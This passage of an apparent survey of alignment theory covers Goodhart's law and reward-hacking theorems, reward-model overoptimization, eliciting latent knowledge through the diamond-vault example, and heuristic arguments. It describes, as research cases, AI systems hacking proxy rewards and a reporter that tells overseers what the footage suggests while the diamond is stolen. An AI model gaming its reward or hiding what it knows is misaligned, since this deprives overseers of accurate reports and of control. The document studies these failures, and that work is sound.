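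The criticism makes little difference to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If behaviour cannot single out one fixed reward function, it cannot single out a richer account that allows values to change or conflict, because the fixed reward functions are still candidates. Cao and colleagues' positive result is more vulnerable to the criticism because it requires the reward function to be the same in both environments. If the woman goes out less often once the café starts closing without notice, she may have been going for the cake all along, or she may have grown tired of cake.

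By assuming a fixed R, Armstrong and Mindermann can define manipulation. An AI "overrides" a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves R badly. If an AI shows her an advertisement that makes her buy things she does not enjoy, it has overridden her, and her purchases do not prove that she wanted them. But the definition has no neutral baseline. Suppose her own imperfect choices get her 0.6 out of a possible 1. An AI that controlled her choices perfectly could get her the full 1, so by this definition an AI that leaves her alone overrides her. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. They attribute the problem to the formalism, which does not yet capture concepts such as self-determination.

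## Theorems on what happens when a proxy is optimized

A reward function that a designer writes down, or that an AI infers from behaviour, is a proxy that will differ at least slightly from what people want. Training an AI to maximize it raises a problem that the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975, when he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually state it as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

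As it stands, the law is not a theorem, because it leaves open which measures it covers, what counts as pressure and how bad the collapse is. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, began by separating four ways in which a proxy can fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, illustrates one of them with a basketball team that drafts players by height, and the example can be stretched to cover all four:

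- Regressional: height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest candidates are usually less exceptional as players than they are as tall people.
- Extremal: the relationship changes at the extremes. The tallest people in the world often have growth disorders that make it hard to run.
- Causal: changing the proxy does not change the goal. Thick-soled shoes make a player taller but no better.
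- Adversarial: other people game the proxy. Candidates who know the rule stand on tiptoe.

In *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Garrabrant stressed that Goodhart's law is "not a single phenomenon". The theorems that followed support his point, since each formalizes a different part of the law.

### Rewards that never disagree

The most cautious thing to ask of a proxy is that improving it should never make matters worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under two reward functions. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

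J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

and unhackable otherwise. Ties are harmless, so one reward may be indifferent where the other has a preference.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower with the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

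That holds if the robot definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't, but it can fail if the robot acts at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, which is worth 1 to the owner and scores 1 on the two-room proxy. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, which is worth 1.9 to the owner but scores only 0.9 on the proxy, so the proxy gives the worse robot the higher score.

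Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies, then either one of them is constant, meaning it values every policy equally, or they rank all policies in exactly the same order. The proof uses the fact that total reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of frequencies, and each non-constant reward function has a direction in that space along which value rises most steeply. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. The stochastic policies fill a solid region, so from a point inside it that step leads to another policy.

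Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, does not help, since these also fill solid regions. A finite list of policies can have a useful proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. The original theorem claimed this for any list with two policies that behave differently, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by adding the condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that ranks one above the other either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

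Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable relative to a person's broader values, though they acknowledge that this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The theorem shows that the reward and the values disagree somewhere among the possible policies, but not that training will lead to that disagreement or that it will matter much. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on clean dishes and very well by its owner's values. That is enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable, even though a robot learning to wash dishes would not solve climate change.

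### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study how much harm a proxy can do when it omits some of what a person cares about. In their example, a recommender system affects ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer's utility is the sum of these four quantities. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the quantities can add up to at most 100. The designer does best with 5 of each, for a total utility of 20.

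Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 3 while diversity and well-being start at 6.4, for a total of 18.8. If the system's reward counts only revenue and engagement, the system moves attention towards them. The total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls. It ends at 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at zero.

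Their main theorem concerns worlds where an attribute can fall much further than that. It assumes that utility increases with every attribute, that every attribute uses up limited resources, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. Diminishing returns usually make the last condition hold. Under these assumptions, for any utility level u, optimizing a proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually takes the person's utility below u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

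To prove this, consider the possible states worth at least u to the person. By the last assumption, one of them has the highest proxy score in this set. From that state, the system can raise the score further by taking a little from a neglected attribute and spending the freed resources on a rewarded one. The states with the highest proxy scores are therefore all worth less than u, and a system that keeps improving its score ends up in one of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse: if the last condition fails, some incomplete proxy avoids this outcome.

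They describe two remedies. One is to build a system that leaves the attributes the proxy omits exactly as they were, which is hard without a list of them. The other is for a person to keep revising the proxy so that it rewards whatever matters most at the time. This improves matters if the system changes the world slowly compared with the revisions, wastes no resources, and does not interfere with the person's ability to revise the proxy.

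A proxy can reward every attribute that matters and still get the trade-offs wrong. Neth argued in 2026 that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered too few kinds of proxy. Cross and colleagues, who discuss this criticism, prove that when the possible states are bounded, a proxy that rewards every attribute can lower the person's utility to η or less exactly when some efficient state is worth η or less to her. An efficient state is one where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. In the recommender example, revenue of 10 and zero for everything else is efficient, and it is worth 10 to her. So a proxy that values all four attributes, but values revenue far above the rest, can do as much damage as one that rewards only revenue.

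### A proxy that is wrong in one place

Cross and colleagues model a test that developers could run on a proxy before relying on it. The test compares the AI's value for many randomly sampled states of the world with the human value. The AI passes if the probability that the two differ by more than a tolerance α is less than β. Both value functions are continuous and run from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. A state of the world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box.

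An AI's value function is catastrophic if optimizing it ever more powerfully drives the expected human value to the lowest possible level, whatever the optimization method and whatever states were likely at the start. The theorem is that for every human value function, and for every α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic value function passes the test. The proof builds one by copying the human values almost everywhere and adding a spike at the state people like least, which gives that state the value 1. If the spike is thin enough, random sampling rarely hits it, but a powerful enough optimizer finds it because it is the highest point.

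In a finite example from Cross and colleagues, two trains approach two switches at a railway junction. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains collide, at 0. An AI that agrees on the first three but values the collision at 1 is wrong about only a quarter of the settings, and it will crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, a test rules out every catastrophic proxy only if it permits no errors. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so a proxy could be wrong about just one of them and still be catastrophic.

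Like the theorem on hackable rewards, this is an existence result. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked value function is not natural and that their result gives no indication of how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce. The obvious choice is to give simpler functions higher probability, but changing the programming language used to measure simplicity can make any particular function as probable or improbable as one likes.

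### Where training turns round

Small simulated worlds give some idea of how often proxies go wrong. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated grids, trees and random environments with up to a few hundred states, drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random, and optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

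Their explanation is geometric, and it fits the three-state world of Waiting, Effort and Payoff, where Marklund and colleagues showed that a small reward for Effort can be ruinous. Describe each policy by the share of time that the agent spends in each state. (Karwowski and colleagues count state–action pairs and give later ones less weight, but the reasoning is the same.) The possible policies form a triangle with these corners:

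| Corner | True reward per step | Altered reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in Effort | −1 | 1 |
| Always move (the round trip) | 0.19 | 0.21 |

An agent starts by moving or staying at random, and training always changes its policy in the direction that raises the altered reward fastest. At first the agent spends more time in Payoff, so the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches an edge of the triangle, it follows that edge to the round trip, which is the best policy under the true reward. But the altered reward still rises along the next edge, so training continues to the corner where the agent stays in Effort, and the true reward drops from 0.19 to −1.

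The arrows for the true and the altered reward differ by only 5 degrees in this triangle. A smaller angle generally makes a drop in the true reward less likely, but each turn at an edge adds another chance of a drop. The turns also make the proxy rise more and more slowly per unit of distance, so a drop is more likely late in training than early.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer does not know the true reward but is sure that its arrow lies within an angle θ of the proxy's arrow. Training should stop as soon as

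(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow).

The left side depends on the angle between the path and the proxy's arrow. When it drops below the right side, that angle exceeds 90° − θ. Some reward within θ of the proxy then makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the path, so it falls along the path, and it could be the true reward. On the last edge of the triangle, the gain per unit of distance is about 0.036 times the length of the arrow, so the left side is below the right side when θ is more than about 2 degrees. A designer who allows for 5 degrees therefore stops at the round trip, while one who wrongly believes that the proxy is within 1 degree of the true reward lets training continue to the worst policy.

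In the simulations, the rule prevented every drop, but it reduced the reward by 10 to 44 percent on average, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule is designed to prevent a drop in every possible true reward that the designer has not excluded, and most of those would have kept rising.

### Errors with heavy tails

The theorems so far treat proxies as fixed functions that are right in some places and wrong in others. A statistical approach treats the error as random. Let V be the true value of an AI's answer, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the proxy score be U = V + X, where X is an error independent of V.

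If X is also normal with variance 1, an answer that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. X could instead have the same variance but a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. With the density 2 / (π(1 + x²)²), for example, the expected true value rises to about 1.5 at a score of 3 and then falls, to about 0.4 at a score of 10 and about 0.04 at 100.

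The reason is that a score of 10 can arise in different ways. With normal errors, a value of 5 plus an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 plus an error of 10, because two moderately rare events together are far more likely than one extremely rare event. With the heavy-tailed error, a value of 0 plus an error of 10 is about 18,000 times as likely as 5 and 5. In the heavy-tailed case, a higher score is therefore more certain to come from the error and gives less information about the answer.

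*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train a language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which is 0 if the two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as the trained model more often gives answers that the original rarely gave. Developers hope the penalty keeps the trained model to answers that the reward model scores accurately.

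Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely. If the original model's scores have a heavy tail, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with an average score above M and a KL divergence below ε. To build one, take answers that score above some large number t, and give them one time in t/10. They add at least 10 to the average score. If the original model gave such answers with probability q, the cost is roughly

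(10/t) × ln(10 / (tq)).

With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. For the error above, making one answer in a thousand score over 10,000 requires a KL divergence of about 0.02, and making one in 100,000 score over a million requires about 0.0003. The average true value hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. With normal errors, raising the average score by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 25, and the change that achieves this minimum also raises the average true value by 5.

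Their positive theorem shows that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the developers relax the penalty. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak law, under which too much optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful.

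The heavy-tail theorem does not imply that training will find the bad policies. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence will more likely both grow under an ordinary penalty, which may allow good outcomes. Capping the reward rules out the problem but can introduce others. For instance, a share-trading AI whose reward and penalty are capped would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

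### Measured tails and measured curves

To find out which theorem applies, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores given by two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each reward model scored 30,000 strings of random text, and the larger one also scored 16,000 answers by another language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores on random text, which were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would score very highly. If one in every hundred of a language model's answers were the best string they found, the language model would have a KL divergence of 13 and its average score would rise by only about 0.02.

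This is evidence for light tails but not proof. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and a heavy tail consists of rare cases that a sample tends to miss. The measurements are also of scores, while the theorem for light tails requires the errors to be light-tailed.

Light tails and independence together predict that optimizing a reward model should keep improving the answers. Experiments had already shown otherwise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so that they could measure the true reward as often as they liked. They trained proxy reward models on its verdicts and optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score for reinforcement learning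 fits

d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. By this formula the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at a distance 2.7 times as large, after which the model is worse than when it started. Larger reward models had gentler declines.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption failed, because answers with large errors may be bad for the same reasons that the reward model misjudges them. Without independence, optimization can fail even if errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. In their example, only middling answers, with true values between −1 and 1, have any error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, so the expected true value stays below 1 however high the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's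 law* (2025) gives a formalization that does not assume independence.

Later work confirmed the shape of the curve more than the formula. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and others used methods that train directly on people's preferences, with no reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. Quality again rose and then fell. The 2022 formula fitted well, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect.

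### Staying close to known behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose proxies. A traffic engineer may reward a few self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter journey times. But maximizing average speed leads the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flows freely while the vehicles on the ramps never arrive.

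Their definition therefore refers to a base policy, a known and acceptable way of behaving. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 in the situations that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This rightly excludes proxies that were unrelated to the goal from the start, and optimization that gives mediocre results but still improves on the base policy.

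They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how much more time the new policy spends in situations that the base policy rarely visits. The theorem assumes that the new policy visits only situations that the base policy also visits. The proof subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy, with both in standard units. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the base policy, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average shifts by at most √((1 − r²) χ²) when the policy changes. Any proxy gain beyond that bound must come from the true reward.

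Suppose the base policy in the three-state world moves or stays at random. The altered reward then has a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. For the round trip, χ² is only 0.005, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.06 standard deviations (the actual gain is 0.07). For staying in Effort, where the base policy spends about one percent of its time, χ² is about 100. The theorem then guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.78, and it does fall by 0.78. So a correlation of 0.99 does not rule out the worst policy in this three-state world, but a designer who computed the bound would choose the round trip.

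The bound also accounts for the strategy that defeats the KL penalty. In the heavy-tailed example, a model that scores above 10,000 on one answer in a thousand has a KL divergence of only 0.02, but its χ² is nearly 5 million, because χ² rises steeply when a model does something much more often than a base policy that almost never did it.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on these quantities in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, in a small gridworld, and with a language model. Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking. In the traffic simulation, the true reward (minus the total commuting time, in thousands) was −2.3 for the base policy, −57 after optimizing the proxy alone, and −1.15 with the best χ² penalty. In the insulin simulation, a penalty on changes in individual actions did not improve on the base policy, because giving slightly less insulin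 each time changes each action only a little but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in the situations reached, including glucose levels, did work. For the language model, the χ² penalty was only slightly better than the usual KL penalty. The results for each penalty use the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer could not observe in practice.

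### One law or several

The definitions of failure are related but not interchangeable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) connects two of them by applying Skalse and colleagues' definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that scores highest on the proxy. In that case, apart from ties, a proxy is hackable if and only if optimizing it produces reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. Over all stochastic policies, however, nearly every proxy is hackable, including many that would improve on the base policy when optimized.

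The altered reward in the three-state world fails by both definitions, but its rewards never exceed 20, so the heavy-tail theorem does not apply to it. In the heavy-tailed example, the true value falls back only to what the original model achieved, so the example is not reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean no better than before optimization, while Cross and colleagues use it to mean the worst possible outcome.

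Goodhart's law is therefore better described as a family of concepts. Their theorems all involve a true objective, a proxy that agrees with it in some respect, and increasingly strong optimization of the proxy, but they define agreement and harm differently. The heavy-tail result is a strict form of the regressional variant, and the spike is an extreme case of the extremal variant. None of the theorems covers the adversarial variant, because none includes other people who respond to the proxy for their own reasons.

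The theorems also differ in what a company could check before releasing a chatbot. It doesn't need to test whether its reward model is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because their theorem already gives the answer. It can measure how often the reward model disagrees with people on sampled answers, but Cross and colleagues' theorem implies that no rate above zero rules out a catastrophe. Checking whether Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies would require a list of what the reward leaves out, and a company with that list could add the missing items. The company can easily sample the tails of the scores, except at the far extremes, where they matter most.

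The angle θ and the correlation r are more practical, because the company could estimate both by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour. The stopping rule also requires estimating how often a policy takes each action in each state, which is hard in large environments. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound requires χ², which they estimated by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Of the guarantees here, theirs is the closest to one a company could compute.

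Even then, r is a correlation with the verdicts of experts, who act as a black-box judge and whose verdicts may themselves be a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues faced this problem in their language-model experiment, where a large reward model stood in for the true reward. In their other simulations, they also trained a policy directly on the true reward to see how well a policy could do. They skipped this step for the language model because, with enough optimization, it could hack the "true" reward as well.

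## Eliciting latent knowledge as a worst-case problem

Experts who act as a black-box judge can only assess what they see. An AI that understands a situation better than they do may bring about an outcome they approve of while knowing something that would change their verdict. Researchers call information that a model uses internally but does not report "latent knowledge". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how developers could train a model to report it, however the model turns out to work internally.

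### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate. She can only watch the room through a camera. An AI runs the machinery with the help of a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed series of actions. The AI searches through many series of actions and picks one whose predicted footage the owner would like.

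Some of these actions would keep a thief out, while others would let him take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The owner would approve of both, because the predicted footage looks the same. But the predictor's calculations must have included the picture somewhere, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show after the theft. The owner could install more cameras, but an AI that searches widely enough may find a way to fool those too.

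Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second part of the model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious way to train it is to use cases that people fully understand, such as clumsy break-ins, and to reward correct answers. Two very different reporters would get full marks:

- The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that tracks the diamond and puts it into words.
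- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the training cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers. When a picture hides the theft, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". The owner learns nothing from the simulator's answer that she could not see for herself. Mistakes in the training answers would favour the simulator, because it would reproduce them. Christiano and colleagues assume there are none, to give training the best chance of producing the translator.

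The example of the woman in the café raised a similar problem, since several accounts of what she wanted fitted everything she did. The two reporters, by contrast, do behave differently, but only in cases where nobody can supply the right answer.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues work on the problem by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a world in which that training produces a bad reporter. The world may be simplified and unlikely, but it has to be logically consistent and physically possible. Unless the builder can show that the breaker's counterexample is invalid, the proposal fails and the builder tries another.

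The breaker usually assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. The owner's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator would find the points where the diamond is and report the matching value of the owner's variable.

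One proposal changes the training data by having a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer now makes mistakes in training, but the translator does not.

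The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter also does perfectly in training, so training may choose it. It fails later, when the AI tampers with the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The builder could have AI assistants teach people such facts. But acquiring knowledge by training a network may require far fewer resources than doing science, and Christiano and colleagues want a method that requires only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone. Within that limit, the predictor may still have knowledge that nobody can explain to the people who supply the answers.

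In another proposal, the builder keeps the data unchanged and penalizes any reporter that relies on results the predictor computes late. The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes the footage. The translator needs only the events, while the simulator needs the footage, so the penalty falls on the simulator.

The breaker's counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, even though he may still steal it. A reporter could then answer "yes" as soon as it can tell either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This reporter can answer earlier than the translator, so it receives a smaller penalty.

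Christiano and colleagues used the game to test other penalties, including penalties on a reporter's complexity and computing time. They found none that clearly survived, though they thought that cleverly chosen data might rescue the penalty on computing time. The game partly provides the outside check that Aaronson wanted, because a counterexample can show that a builder is wrong without an experiment. But a flawed proposal can survive if the breaker fails to think of a counterexample.

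### A case that may never arise

Christiano and colleagues insist on the worst case because a method that works on AI systems about as capable as people may stop working soon after AI surpasses that level. Any method that relies on people outwitting the AI has this weakness, and developers may get little warning and little time to replace it. That time now looks shorter. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance that developers will have superintelligence within a year if they do not slow down.

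"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that looking for a method that works in the worst case might be easier than looking for one that works in practice, because researchers can test many proposals on simple imaginary predictors in the time it would take to run one experiment on a real one.

The obvious objection is that the worst case may never occur. A reporter trained on easy questions may also answer hard ones honestly. Or people may be able to use weaker AI systems, whose work they can check piece by piece, to solve the problem for stronger ones. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge both hopes. The breaker only has to show that a bad reporter is possible, not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues' value function with a hidden spike has the same limitation.

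The objection is a good reason to run experiments as well, but the game is still useful. Experimenters can use a counterexample to decide which failure to look for, and a penalty that fails in one contrived world may still be worth using in the real one. The game is less reliable when a proposal survives, because this shows only that nobody has thought of a world that breaks it. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

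### What the predictor knows

To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer, and knew the answer was wrong. Christiano and colleagues write that they have no formal definition of knowledge and do not expect to have one until somebody solves the problem. Instead, they offer signs of knowledge, such as that the fact in question affects what the camera shows, that some feature of the model's calculations reliably tracks the fact, and that this feature improves the model's predictions. They allow that a model might show all the signs without knowing the fact. People decide disputed cases, so this game also has a black-box judge.

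This is enough to refute proposals, because the thief with the picture is a clear case. But "know" has no precise definition yet, just as "calculable" had none before Turing. Without one, nobody can prove that a training method works for every model it could produce, including the unclear cases.

Unclear cases are easy to construct. Suppose the predictor has learned from past footage that the picture never changes again after a certain flicker. It will predict the footage after a theft perfectly, and one of its features tracks tampering, but it may have no representation of the diamond. If its reporter says the diamond is still there, one person could call this concealment and another ignorance.

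Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to what they call narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. This excludes, for instance, how an AI that knows about viruses should answer someone who believes that bad air causes flu. They think the narrow version may be enough for safety, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy in some predicted future, something has already gone wrong. The restriction deals with ambiguity about the world but does not help with the flicker, where the question about the diamond has a clear answer and only the predictor's knowledge is in doubt.

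Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for belief does not help either. After the thief rigs the camera, the footage is the same whether or not he takes the diamond. The predictor would therefore make the same prediction whatever it had observed about the theft, so by this test it has no belief about the theft, even if its calculations track the diamond out of the building.

### Arguments weaker than proof

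ARC next asked why the footage shows a diamond. If the owner can tell, she does not have to find out what the predictor knows. Normally the footage shows a diamond because the diamond is in the room and the camera is recording it. After the theft, it shows one because of the picture. An appendix to the 2021 report had already described the goal as distinguishing the ordinary causal history behind good-looking footage from the alternatives.

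To make this exact, we need to define what counts as a reason for a computation's result. A proof is the strictest kind of reason, but proofs about large networks are very hard to find. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to formalize a weaker kind, which they call a heuristic argument.

Their main example comes from prime numbers. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If we know nothing that connects a number x with x + 2, we can presume that their chances of being prime are independent, and estimate that both are prime about one time in 430. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it likelier to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent. Presuming independence for x and x + 1 also gives one in 430, but one of them is always even, so no two neighbouring numbers above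 2 are both prime. A heuristic argument, unlike a proof, is therefore always open to revision.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, a "heuristic estimator", that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. A proof checker stays silent until it has a valid proof, but the estimator must always answer. They list six properties that a good one should have:

1. Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
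2. Its estimates add up, so that its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
3. Given a proof, in suitable form, that a quantity is at least zero, it never estimates that quantity below zero.
4. Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
5. Neither does repeating or reordering arguments.
6. If no argument connects two quantities, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

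They knew of no estimator with all six. A simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. Suppose A and B are two yes-or-no facts about which nobody can prove anything. Exactly one of four things is true: both hold, only A holds, only B holds, or neither does. The candidate gives each a probability of one half, so the four probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

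Presuming independence everywhere is not good enough either. One small circuit with three input bits outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates gives 1. Each gate gives 1 on three of the eight inputs, so if the gates were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 30/64 (about 0.47). But the gates share an input and usually agree, and the true probability is 0.25. A good estimator should start near 0.47 and move to 0.25 once somebody points out the shared input.

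Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. Suppose three unknown quantities are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is 1 raises the guess to 1, but if the other two are both −1, the sum is −1 and the original guess was closer. Someone who chooses which true arguments to present can therefore mislead even an ideal estimator. This is a problem for a tool meant to deal with an AI that may be choosing what people see.

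### An outrageous coincidence

None of this can help with neural networks unless their behaviour has reasons that somebody could state. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its hope that it does on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, mathematicians would expect an explanation. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turned this into a conjecture about circuits.

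A circuit is reversible if every gate in it is, so that one can always work back from the output to the input. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture states that there exists an algorithm V, running in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input), which takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

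- for every C with property P, there exists some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1; and
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

A random circuit would have property P only by an extraordinary coincidence. When n = 10, the circuit acts on 30 bits, and about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We should expect about a thousand such cases, and the chance that there are none, as P requires, is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits do have P, however, and their structure can explain why. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones.

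The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has a short hint explaining why, which a fast program V can check, and that almost no random circuit has such a hint. Unlike a proof checker, V may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones.

Neyman reached this version after discarding others. The first concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. It failed because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without using an explanation. Many natural kinds of random circuit also turn out to give a constant output, so there was often no coincidence to explain. Sampling doesn't work for property P because, for large n, random inputs would almost never reveal a violation, even in a circuit with astronomically many. Random reversible circuits are thought to scramble their inputs well, which avoids the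 problem of constant outputs.

Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture, and both look very hard. Neyman suspects that if it is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance. If V had to reject every random circuit that lacks P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that every puzzle without a solution has a short proof that it has none. The actual conjecture is weaker, so refuting it would show that NP ≠ coNP (assuming that P is rare among random circuits) and therefore that P ≠ NP, a famous unproved conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

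The conjecture could also be true without capturing Gowers's idea. It doesn't require π to describe the circuit's structure, so some V might work with advice that explains nothing. Neyman acknowledges this, and thinks that if the answer turns on some unilluminating technicality, the conjecture will more probably come out true than false. Like many definitions of deception, this one is exact but may not capture the intended idea.

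### Matching a random sample

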